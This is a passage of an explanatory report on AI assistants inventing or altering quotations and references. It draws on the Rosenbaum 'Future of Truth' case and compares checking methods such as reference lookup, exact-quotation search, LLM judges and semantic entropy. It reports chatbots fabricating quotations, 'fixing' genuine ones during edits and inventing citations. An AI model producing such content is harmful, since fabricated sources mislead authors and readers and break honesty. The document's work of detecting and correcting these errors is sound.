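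Nine of the biographer's rules are simple: British spelling, day-month-year dates, metric units, the past tense, "Calder" and never "Ruth", no semicolons, no headings, no rhetorical questions and no changes to quotations. The other three involve counting words: at most 35 in a sentence, at most 120 in a paragraph, and between 450 and 550 in each reply.

Suppose the assistant keeps each simple rule in 99% of replies and each counting rule in 90%. These rates are invented, but 90% is not especially pessimistic. A reply of 500 words might have 25 sentences, and even if each one has a 99.6% chance of being short enough, the chance that all of them are is only about 90%. If failures are independent, the share of replies that keep all twelve rules is

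0.99^9 × 0.90^3 ≈ 0.67

So about ten of the thirty replies would break at least one rule, even if the assistant followed the style sheet equally well throughout.

Shortening the style sheet helps much more if the biographer removes the three counting rules than if she removes three simple ones. Without the counting rules, the share of perfect replies would rise from 67% to 91%, leaving two or three faulty replies instead of ten, while removing three simple rules would raise it only to 69%. The biographer could still enforce the length limits by having a program check the replies afterwards.

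Now suppose that the rates slip during the conversation, and that by the thirtieth turn they are 97% for the simple rules and 80% for the counting rules. The share of perfect replies would then be

0.97^9 × 0.80^3 ≈ 0.39

The average late reply would still follow about eleven of the twelve rules. But three in five would break at least one, so the biographer might think the assistant had forgotten the style sheet.

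Pasting the style sheet into every request is one way to limit the loss of compliance. At 150 words, the sheet would add only 4,500 words to the whole conversation. Zhu and Yuan found that placing the active rule before each turn recovered about 62% of the lost compliance on average, though their conversations had only one rule.

The pasted copy has to be up to date. If the biographer switches to imperial units halfway through but keeps pasting the old sheet, the assistant will probably go on using metric. When Zhu and Yuan deliberately supplied an outdated rule after the user had changed or withdrawn it, models followed the outdated rule in 26 of 35 cases, but they never did so when the copy was current.

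Repeating the style sheet would also do little to prevent the errors present from the start. Even if it kept the assistant as reliable through all thirty turns as it was at the beginning, the biographer would still have to correct about ten replies, mostly because of the three counting rules.

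## Why authors, editors and reviewers miss the errors

An invented quotation or an overstated claim reaches readers only if everyone who handles the text misses it. For a commercially published book, those people usually include the author, one or more editors, a copy-editor and a proofreader. More than 20 bad quotations reached readers in *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about AI by the American media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum.

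### The Future of Truth

BenBella Books published the book on 12 May through its Matt Holt imprint. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, wrote the foreword, and *Wired* ran an excerpt. Schaub later recalled in the review magazine Kirkus that one of its critics had called the book "a brisk, conversational exploration" of AI. On publication day, Lasica (2026) wrote in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* that Rosenbaum used AI daily "but with a journalist's skeptical eye".

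A week later the *New York Times* reported that the book contained more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations, counting only the sections the paper had examined. The article, republished as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, gives these examples:

| Person quoted | What the book printed | What the *Times* found |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | A passage comparing an AI model to a mirror | Swisher said she never said it. |
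| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations from her book *How Emotions Are Made* | Barrett said that neither is in the book and that both are wrong. |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | A quotation from her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | The words are real, but she said them in a 2023 radio interview. |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | A two-part quotation about efforts to undermine truth | The first part is accurate, but McIntyre did not say the second part verbatim. |

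Some of these errors were much harder to spot than others. Barrett objected to the science as well as the words, because she does not regard emotions as reactions. Another specialist might therefore have doubted the quotations attributed to her. McIntyre said the ideas agreed with his work and only the words "societal value" looked "wonky" to him.

Before the article appeared, Rosenbaum conceded that the book had "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and took full responsibility. He also pointed out that he had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in the acknowledgements. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an October essay for *Fortune*, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number of quotations that failed scrutiny at 26. The notes to a November podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), put the number of AI-fabricated quotations at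 about 20. The 26 may include real words credited to the wrong source.

In the *Fortune* essay, Rosenbaum explains how the errors got into the book. He says he wrote it over four years and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. The book, which has more than 400 citations, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged some of the citations. He says the early AI errors, such as dead links, false DOIs and quotations with no source, were easy to catch. During 15 months of editing, however, the AI "fixed" some quotations, and some errors that read cleanly survived.

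He had earlier described another way errors could have entered. According to beSpacific's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren’t Remotely Ready for AI*, an extract from a *New York* magazine article, he would ask the AI for quotations on a subject. Some were excellent, most were usable and a few were "staggeringly wrong".

The known errors fit a mixture of the two. An edit that smoothed a real sentence could have produced McIntyre's half-accurate quotation. But an edit is less likely to have created two Barrett quotations that appear nowhere in her book, or to have attributed Broussard's radio remarks to a book. Those errors look more like answers to a request for quotations. Earlier drafts could settle the matter, because a quotation that the AI altered during editing should be correct in a draft from before the edit.

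Outsiders have also questioned how much of the book Rosenbaum wrote. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, reports that AI-detection software rated 53% of it as AI-generated, but Rosenbaum says AI never wrote a page. Such software makes mistakes, and even an accurate rating would not show where the quotations came from.

The amount of editing is weak evidence that anyone checked the quotations. Five rounds and 4,000 changes average 800 changes a round, but a tracked change records new wording, and an editor can make hundreds without opening a source. Harbinger's notes add that some 30 people worked on the book. Suppose each of them had a 10% chance of catching any given false quotation, independently of the others. The chance that one would get past all 30 is

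0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

At that rate, the draft would have needed about 600 bad quotations for 26 to survive, and a book with 400-odd citations is unlikely to have had that many. So most of the 30 people can't have been comparing quotations with their sources. Either checking quotations was not part of their jobs, or they all relied on the same impression that the text sounded right.

### Errors that read well

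Editing removes obvious errors faster than plausible ones, so the remaining errors are harder to find. Suppose a draft contains 100 false statements, 80 obvious and 20 plausible, and each reader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the plausible ones. After three readers, about ten plausible errors remain and almost no obvious ones. The third reader would have found only about three errors and might reasonably think the draft was nearly clean.

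Many people rely on poor quality to recognise false AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed users of language models, and 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Of those, 58% named poor content as the main sign. Of all participants, 14% weren't sure whether they had come across any. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The survey could count only the errors that people had noticed, and people who look for poor content will tend to notice the badly written ones.

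The style of a passage also doesn't reliably show that a machine wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about whether pieces of news came from a person or an AI. Their average ratings for the two kinds of text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone who used them to pick the AI-written text from a random pair, one of each kind, would be right about 51% of the time. Text from small open-weight models was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o.

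That experiment concerned who wrote a text, not whether it was accurate, and human-written articles can also be false. It still matters to editors, who may hope to notice machine-written passages and check them. Literary Hub argues that editors are the people in publishing best placed to notice when a sentence is off, and that they need more time for each book. More time would help them with clumsy prose, but probably much less with an invented quotation that reads well.

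People who said they were familiar with fake news judged the origin of texts somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35, or about 12% of the variation between people. Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 judgements, then declined after about 30 as participants increasingly labelled everything fake. The average participant made only about two judgements, so the evidence for the decline must come from the few who made more than 30. If the decline is real, an editor checking 400 citations in a few long sittings would also become less accurate.

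People do better when their task is to look for factual errors. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 27 people each judged 120 items and were right 84.3% of the time on average. They recognised 90.9% of false relations between things, 89.3% of wrong names or other entities and 86.2% of wrong attributes, though these differences were not statistically significant. The overall score is lower than all three, so participants probably did worse on the true items, rejecting some of them.

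Most editors could not expect results this good from reading alone, because the participants were looking for hallucinations, whereas a proofreader is mainly looking for misprints. Invented quotations may also be harder to recognise than false facts, because a reader can spot a wrong date from general knowledge but rarely knows what Kara Swisher wrote.

### Trust in citations, assistants and authors

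A citation can make a sentence look as though someone has already checked it. The false Barrett quotations came with the title of a real book by a real scientist. An editor could confirm in seconds that the book exists and feel that the quotation was sound, but would have to search the text to find out whether the words are in it. Something similar may have happened with the invented references that passed journal review.

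Harbinger's notes advise treating a citation as the start of a fact-check. Someone still has to open the link and find the exact words on the page.

Psychologists call people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have reason to doubt it "automation bias." Rosenbaum told *New York* magazine that he had kept intending to double-check everything. Landymore, in *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can’t Quit*, quotes him later describing what happened: "We look at it, it looks right." Rosenbaum now says he will be much more suspicious. Yet in the October essay he asked ChatGPT for OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply, although a chatbot can't speak for its maker and may invent an answer. One author's habits can't show how strong the tendency is in general, but they suggest that knowing about it doesn't protect people much.

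Editors similarly defer to authors. *The Bookseller*, a British trade magazine, interviewed anonymous editors about how publishers check nonfiction. One said that editors at a large publisher were expected to trust esteemed academics and well-respected journalists completely. Another had queried a disproven theory about how the moon formed, but the publisher kept it in to placate the author, and the book won an award. The writer Pragya Agarwal called this "status bias".

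A claim that a chatbot invented therefore seems more credible as it nears publication. The author may accept it because the chatbot is usually right, and the editor may accept it because the author is an expert. By then, nothing in the manuscript shows that the claim came from a chatbot.

Disclosure of AI use could help if it were specific. Manchester University Press told *The Bookseller* that its authors must flag any use of generative AI. The Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* also include terms for an author's use of AI in a manuscript. But if an author says only that they used ChatGPT for research and editing, an editor still doesn't know which of 400 citations to check.

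### Rare errors and slow checks

People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This effect is well known in visual search. Luggage screeners, for example, miss a larger share of weapons in X-rays when hardly any bags contain one. Checking citations is a different task, and the experiments above did not vary how common errors were, but false alarms give an editor a good reason to become less vigilant.

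Suppose a list of 400 citations contains eight bad ones, and an editor reading through it doubts 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the sound ones. The editor would flag

8 × 0.9 + 392 × 0.2 ≈ 86

citations, of which only about seven would be bad. After looking up ten or twelve in a row and finding nothing wrong, many people would start to ignore their doubts. If half the citations were bad, more than four in five of the doubts would be justified, and the editor would have every reason to continue.

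Checking citations also takes far longer than generating them. An assistant can produce a page of quotations in seconds. If finding each source and comparing it with the text takes 15 minutes on average, checking 400 citations takes 100 hours. The checker would find an error about every four hours if 26 of the citations were bad, and one every 12 hours or more if only eight were.

Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) argues that fully checking everything the AI supplied would take about as long as doing the research from scratch, because most research time goes into finding and reading sources. Such a check would remove the reason for using AI, and the article suggests that this is why nobody checked Rosenbaum's book thoroughly.

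That is probably too pessimistic for a quotation that comes with a link. An author who has the right page open can search it for the words in under a minute, whereas finding the page may have taken an hour. The argument is stronger for a quotation with no source or the wrong one. Anyone trying to confirm Broussard's words would have searched her book and found nothing before thinking of a radio programme. An invented quotation can take the longest to check, because a failed search doesn't prove that the person never said it.

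### What publishers check and who pays

Most trade publishers, which sell to the general public, do not check the facts in nonfiction books, though many people assume they do. Publishers Weekly (2024) describes their approach as "arm's-length" and says that they mostly leave accuracy to authors. Hayes, in *May the Facts be With You*, quotes an account of the five largest publishers in which an editor might notice a mistake and a lawyer might examine passages that could lead to a defamation suit, but nobody checks every date, quotation or description.

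British practice is similar. One editor told *The Bookseller* that the schedule has no stage for fact-checking. Another had fact-checked perhaps ten books in nearly ten years. Copy-editors may query claims that look wrong, but they work mainly on the language. Hogan notes in *Who Owns the Fact-Checking Problem?* that they are usually freelancers.

Hogan also points out that if an author rewrites heavily after the copy-edit, the text needs another one, which takes time and money. AI makes late changes easier. If an author asks an assistant to tighten a finished chapter, the assistant may alter quotations that someone checked months before.

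University presses do more checking. Manchester University Press sends every book, including those for general readers, to outside experts as a proposal and again as a manuscript. A psychologist might have questioned the Barrett quotations in Rosenbaum's chapter on how social media and fabricated videos affect teenagers. But experts mainly assess the argument. Three to five reviewers assess each NeurIPS paper, and invented references have still got through.

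Contracts help to explain why trade publishers check so little. In the *Model Trade Book Contract* drafted by the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, the author promises that statements of fact "are true or are based upon reasonable research for accuracy". An honest mistake therefore need not break the promise, though using a chatbot's quotation without looking for its source would be hard to call reasonable research. Even some publishers consider such a clause excessive. Guidance from IBPA, an association of independent publishers, compares it to making authors guarantee against typing errors.

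A publisher may also worry that checking facts would make it responsible for errors. A senior editor told *New York* magazine that they had found many errors in manuscripts and asked their employer for help. The employer repeatedly said it could not hire a fact-checker because that would shift responsibility onto the company.

Authors who want a fact-checker usually have to pay for one, at $7,000 to $10,000 or more per book, according to the same article. One author told NPR Illinois (2019) that a $100,000 advance can shrink to about $21,000, which has to cover all the costs of writing the book. At today's prices, a fact-checker would take a third to half of that. Naomi Klein uses her advances to hire three graduate students for magazine-style checking, but she told *The Bookseller* that few writers can afford to.

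Fact-checkers can miss errors too. Johann Hari employed two for *Magic Pill*, a book about weight-loss drugs, and his publisher used a third who had worked for the *New Yorker*. The book still contained inaccurate claims about the journalist Jay Rayner.

### Checking 40 citations out of 400

An editor who can't check everything may check a sample. Suppose that eight of a book's 400 citations are bad and the editor checks 40 chosen at random. The first bad citation has a 360 in 400 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 359 in 399 chance, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all eight is

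(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (353/393) ≈ 0.43

So the editor would find nothing wrong 43% of the time, even if every check was perfect. The result depends heavily on how many citations are bad:

| Bad citations among 400 | Chance that 40 random checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 18% |
| 26 | 6% |

The last row roughly matches Rosenbaum's book, if each of his 26 bad quotations had its own citation and the book had about 400 citations in all. Checking 40 citations at random would then have had a 94% chance of finding at least one bad quotation, and would have taken perhaps ten hours.

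If eight citations are bad, the editor would have to check 124, nearly a third of the list, for a 95% chance of finding even one. Finding one is useful mainly as a warning. A sample of 40 contains on average less than one of the eight, so correcting only the errors found in it would leave almost all of them in the book. For a 95% chance of catching all eight, the editor would have to check 398 of the 400.

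The calculation also assumes that editors choose entries at random, and often they don't. One editor told *The Bookseller* that at a small press they had checked roughly 10% of the facts in a book, usually ones that looked suspicious. If they found errors, they checked more, and if they found enough, they asked an academic to review the text. That is sensible when errors look suspicious, but if all eight bad citations look normal, the editor could check the 40 strangest entries and find none of the eight.

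Checking a single chapter can also miss the errors. Suppose a book has ten chapters with 40 citations each, and eight of the citations are bad, all in a chapter that the author wrote in a hurry. An editor who checks every citation in one randomly chosen chapter has a 90% chance of finding no errors. Checking 40 citations chosen at random from the whole book reduces that chance to about 43%.

### Whether the fault is neglect

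Some critics think these explanations excuse carelessness. *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*, in Miller's Book Review, calls checking quotations "basic hygiene". It argues that authors make mistakes without AI too, but conscientious ones go back through their endnotes and recheck anything odd. Plagiarism Today compares AI to a ghostwriter, arguing that whoever takes credit for a book is also responsible for its contents.

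A good deal of evidence supports them. After the scandal, Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition. He could have commissioned the same work before publication, and it would presumably have found most of the same errors. His explanation that only clean-looking errors survived is also incomplete. The *Times* reporter first asked whether he had a citation for a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military research agency. If the book gave none, the quotation had one of the faults Rosenbaum calls easy to spot.

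Some errors that got through were more obvious. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a 2026 book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin appeared to contain many invented facts and quotations, and that some of the web addresses it cited seemed to still include ChatGPT's name. The NeurIPS paper that cited "Firstname Lastname" had a similarly obvious error. Anyone who read the reference lists carefully could have noticed those web addresses and the placeholder name, so plausibility doesn't explain why they were missed.

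The critics' argument is weaker as a general explanation. Careful authors don't make the news when they catch an assistant's inventions or when nobody has noticed their errors, so we can't tell from the scandals how much care helps. The experiments suggest that careful reading alone would still miss some errors. Rosenbaum had also spent years on the subject and knew that chatbots invent quotations. If neglect means failing to compare each quotation with its source, he was neglectful, but so is most of trade publishing.

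That standard was less dangerous when authors copied quotations out of books themselves. They misread, miscopied and sometimes lost track of where a sentence came from, but they seldom ended up with a fluent paragraph that the quoted person had never written. An author who takes quotations from an assistant needs to compare every one with the source, but publishers still set contracts, schedules and advances as if the author had checked each quotation while copying it out.

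## Which checks catch which errors

Each kind of error needs its own check, and each check misses some errors. For example, an editor who compares every quotation with its source will miss an invented reference attached to a paraphrase.

| Error | Check that can find it | What the check needs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited work doesn't exist | Database lookup | A database that covers the field | A real work that doesn't support the claim |
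| A quotation is invented or altered | Search for the exact words | The text of the source | Genuine words taken out of context |
| A claim goes beyond its source | Comparison of claim and passage | A careful reader or an LLM judge | An accurate report of a bad source |
| An edit changes protected text | Comparison of versions | The earlier version | Errors already in the earlier version |
| The text breaks a countable rule | A short program | A rule that software can measure | Faults of tone or emphasis |
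| A closed-book answer is a guess | Repeated questions | Several fresh answers | A mistake the model always makes |

### Looking up references

A lookup tool splits a reference into its parts, searches for the closest real work and scores how alike the two are. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes one that queries three large databases and responds within seconds. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) rates the similarity of the title, authors and journal out of 100 and combines them:

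score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A reference that scores 80 or more counts as verified, and one that scores below 60 counts as a likely hallucination. A reference can pass even if most of its authors are invented. If the title and journal are right, they contribute 60 and 15 points. An author list that scores only 20 contributes another 5, which brings the total to 80.

Badalova and Mayr tried five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 bad ones, including real works with wrong details.

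| Tool | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

Many false alarms came from errors in reading PDFs and from gaps in the databases, so a clean list of references would probably produce fewer. Even at these rates, a tool can save work. In a book with 400 citations, eight of them bad, Hallucinator would flag about seven of the bad ones and 155 of the sound ones. The editor would look up 162 references instead of 400 and miss one of the bad ones.

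A failed lookup doesn't prove that a work is invented. In Naboulsi's study, automatic lookup agreed with a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't tell a non-existent work from one the databases didn't cover. Academic databases omit US court decisions, for instance, so the study checked those against a legal database and treated a missing case as unverifiable.

### Correcting references with a lookup

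In an April 2026 study, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a lookup can repair references as well as flag them. With web search alone, three models produced entirely correct bibliographic entries for 50.9% of real papers. The researchers then added a tool called clibib, which fetches a paper's record from publishers' and libraries' databases without using a language model.

In one design, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call the tool while writing an entry. This corrected 43.4% of the wrong details but made 4.8% of the right ones wrong. In the other design, each of the three models wrote an entry, software fetched the record, and the model revised its entry against that record. This corrected 52.3% of the wrong details and made only 0.8% of the right ones wrong. The share of entirely correct entries rose to 78.3%, so a list of 50 references would contain about 11 faulty entries instead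 of 25.

The lookup was much better at filling in missing details than at correcting invented ones. In the first design, it filled in 49% of missing details and corrected 18% of invented ones and 15% of those that belonged to another paper. About 11% of lookups found nothing, and the share was higher for recent papers.

The 78.3% is probably optimistic. The software in the second design looked up each paper by the address or identifier in the benchmark's records, which a writer with a doubtful reference wouldn't have. The researchers had also used clibib to build much of the answer key, and counted an author list as correct if the first surname matched. The safer conclusion is that a model should copy bibliographic details from a record once someone has confirmed that it is the right one.

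### Searching for a quotation

An editor can check a quotation by opening the cited work and searching for the words. If the search fails, searching for a distinctive run of four or five words may turn up a version with different punctuation or a line break. Software can check every quotation in a book this way if the author has kept the sources as searchable text.

False alarms are rare when the text is clean. In Zhang and colleagues' test with medical guidelines, a strict search would have wrongly flagged only about five of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations, all because of small formatting differences. Scanned books cause more false alarms because the scanning software may misread letters.

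The search has to cover the cited work, not just the web. Meredith Broussard did say the words that *The Future of Truth* attributed to her book, but not in that book, so a web search might have found them and missed the error.

A quotation can also match its source exactly and still be misleading out of context. Suppose Ruth Calder, the fictional engineer, wrote, "Nobody can now claim that the piers were unsafe." A draft in which she admits "the piers were unsafe" would pass an exact-match check. The editor needs to read at least the whole sentence in the source, and preferably the paragraph.

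### Comparing a claim with its source

Overstatement is harder to detect because someone has to decide what a passage establishes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and web pages, with human-reviewed labels. One claim was that the Taylor series in calculus is a finite sum of terms. The cited textbook covers the subject but describes an infinite sum, so a judge should reject the claim.

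The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the claims that the researchers had deliberately altered, depending on the type of alteration. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources did support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet the differences in their overall scores for factual support were within the margin of error. All the pairs came from one long report.

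A checker can be strict or lenient, and the choice largely determines the result. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. These are three of them:

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
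| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

When the researchers ran the checkers on the same AI-written answers, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers also flagged different sentences. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another rated 60% to 80% as supported.

*Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that real errors are much harder to find than planted ones. In this study, a "quotation error" is a misreported source, with or without quotation marks. One of its two datasets, SciFact, contains short scientific claims written for testing. The other contains 222 usable citations from leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

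The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. On claims that the source contradicted, Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 86% on SciFact but 12% on the journal citations. If the two shares were equal, a score of 12% would mean that the model caught about one error in eight and that about one flag in eight was right. Training models for the task helped, but the best score on the journal errors was only 29%.

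Part of that gap comes from the labels. The researchers counted partly supported citations as contradicted, so they marked a model wrong if it answered that a passage gave too little information. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier, but their mistakes are familiar. One model accepted the claim that Nigerians were the largest group of doctors in the United States who had trained in sub-Saharan Africa, although the source said only that their number had grown the most. More text didn't always help. Qwen-Plus scored 19% on the journal errors when given an abstract and ten selected sentences, but 11% when given the whole paper.

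Goo and colleagues found a similar drop when they tried to guarantee a catch rate. Their method takes citations that people have labelled as bad and sorts them from lowest to highest by the checker's score for support. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the software flags anything that scores no higher than the 90th. It should catch at least 90% of new bad citations, provided they resemble the old ones. But a cut-off based on plainly irrelevant passages caught only 37% of the bad citations whose passages were on the right subject.

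LLM judges do better in some other tests. In *GANDR* (2026), a legal tool flagged 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. The annotators saw only the claims that the tool had extracted, so the 87.5% doesn't account for any it failed to extract. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a judge's labels for citations in Chinese legal reports agreed closely with an expert's (0.82 out of a possible 1). The best judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences in summaries, which would mean 40 to 57 disagreements in a 400-sentence draft.

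An LLM judge is useful for deciding what to read first, but it may pass overstated claims. A strict judge suits a short, important passage, where an editor has time to check every flag.

### Comparing versions and counting

A program that compares two versions of a text finds every changed character, but after a heavy edit, the person reading the results may face thousands of changes and miss some. It is easier to extract the quotations, numbers, names and references from both versions and compare only those. If the author asked for none of them to change, every difference needs an explanation.

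The comparison only works if the author has kept a version from before the edit. It also can't show which version is right. If the earlier draft already misquoted Calder, the two versions will match and the comparison will miss the error.

A program is also the best way to check a countable rule, such as a word limit or a ban on semicolons. An LLM judge can be far too lenient. The program still needs a precise rule. For example, the author has to decide whether quotations count towards the word limit, and the program may split a sentence after "Dr."

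### Asking the same question several times

Semantic entropy is a way to detect guesses without consulting a source. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the version most later studies use. The model answers a question several times, and software groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

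H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose ten answers about the target of the drug sotorasib split into groups of five, three and two:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If all ten agree, p is 1 and H is 0. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. A high H suggests that the model is guessing.

Researchers usually measure such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. It can raise false alarms when answers differ only in detail. For example, a model sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998 as the date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the method treated these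 as different answers.

The larger weakness is that semantic entropy misses mistakes the model repeats. If all ten answers name the same wrong target, H is 0, just as it would be if they were all right. Farquhar and colleagues said their method doesn't cover such errors, and Tan, Sun and colleagues measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They called an error consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors, which is no better than chance. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors.

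Popular misconceptions cause similar trouble. On a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58.

In long answers, one false claim can make the next harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one. For example, a model that has invented a university for someone may then name a professor there with little measured uncertainty. The four models tested were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

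A writer can roughly check an answer by asking the same question in several new chats. If the answers differ, the writer has good reason to look the answer up. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct, especially if the assistant searches the web, because it may find the same mistaken page each time.

### Self-checks, second models and warnings

**Asking the assistant to check itself.** Farquhar and colleagues also had models judge whether their own answers were true. This method had an average AUROC of 0.70, lower than semantic entropy's. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a similar method scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on varying errors and between 0.53 and 0.75 on consistent ones. Self-checking therefore catches some errors that repeated answers miss, but not reliably. These were small open models, and newer assistants may judge themselves better.

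A request to "check this" also leaves the assistant free to answer from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch's second design worked better because it gave the model a correct record. An author can do the equivalent by supplying the source and asking for the exact passage that supports each claim, then searching the source for it.

**Using a second model.** Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the detector's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88 for a small Qwen model's consistent errors on science questions.

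A writer can't read that internal activity, but can ask another company's model the same question without showing it the first answer. Agreement between models, which Naser also examined as a sign that a reference is real, is more reassuring than one model giving the same answer several times. It still isn't proof, because models learn from many of the same web pages.

**Telling the assistant not to invent anything** helps, but its answers still need checking. In Earn Honest Dollar's test, models made up a fifth of the missing details even after a warning. In Naboulsi's experiment, the share of answers with at least one citation fell from 67.7% for a plain question to 31.9% when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The answers that still had citations averaged slightly more of them (about 1.4, up from 1.3), so the warning mainly increased the number of answers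 with no citations. The drop in citations doesn't show that the remaining ones were sound.

Asking an assistant for citations can make it more likely to fabricate them. When Naboulsi's prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to about 45%. An author who needs references should therefore tell the assistant that it may return none, and repeat this in a long chat, where the assistant can stop following earlier instructions.

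### Checking one paragraph

Suppose an assistant has written this for the biography of Calder (all the sources are invented):

"The bridge opened eleven months late. Calder blamed the weather, writing in her memoir that 'rain held us back more than money ever did'. In that period, 70% of British road bridges opened late (Harmer, 1988)."

The editor lists each claim, finds the passage that should support it and copies that passage into a record. The times are rough estimates that assume the sources are available as searchable text.

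| Claim | Source passage | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened eleven months late | Contract: "complete by 1 May 1931". Newspaper, 2 April 1932: "opened yesterday" | Correct, but the draft cites no source | 8 |
| Calder's words | Memoir, page 212: "Rain held us back more than money did that winter." | "Ever" added, "that winter" lost | 5 |
| Harmer (1988) exists | Database record: Harmer and Lowe, 1988 | Second author missing | 2 |
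| 70% of British road bridges opened late | Harmer and Lowe, page 14: "Of 40 Scottish road bridges with surviving records, 28 opened late." | Right percentage, wrong scope | 10 |

Automatic checks would have caught only some of these errors. An exact search would have caught the quotation. The lookup formula above would have passed the reference, because an author score of 50 gives a total of 87.5. A search of the article for "70%" would have found nothing, although 28 out of 40 is 70%. Only someone who read the passage would have noticed that the figure covers Scottish bridges with surviving records.

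The corrected paragraph reads:

"The bridge opened eleven months late. Calder blamed the weather, writing in her memoir: 'Rain held us back more than money did that winter.' Such delays were common in Scotland, where 28 of the 40 road bridges with surviving records opened late (Harmer and Lowe, 1988)."

The editor also adds a note citing the contract and the newspaper. The whole check, including five minutes for the corrections, takes half an hour, or 15 minutes for each of the two works the draft cited. Anyone can later use the record to check a revised sentence against the saved passage in about a minute.

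### New rules in 2026

Some research outlets have begun to penalise invented references. Badalova and Mayr cite a statement from the organisers of ACL 2026 on desk-rejecting papers that contain them, which means rejecting the papers without leaving the decision to reviewers. They also cite a *Nature* news report that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from arXiv.

There is some evidence that checking before publication works, since ACL's final checks caught more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. But that count doesn't show how many the checks missed, and no one appears to have done a before-and-after measurement of either penalty. Disclosure rules look weaker, because none of the papers with invented references at the conferences Bienz and colleagues studied had disclosed using AI to generate citations.

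A fair penalty requires a person to confirm each case, since the tools that Badalova and Mayr tested wrongly flagged between 28% and 75% of sound references. It also requires a clear definition of fabrication. Naboulsi counts a real work with the wrong year or journal as an ordinary error, and a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication. By that standard, the missing co-author in the Calder paragraph would be an ordinary error.

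Penalties for invented references also don't apply to real sources that are misreported. An author could avoid both penalties by replacing every invented reference with a real paper on the same subject, even if none of those papers supported the text.
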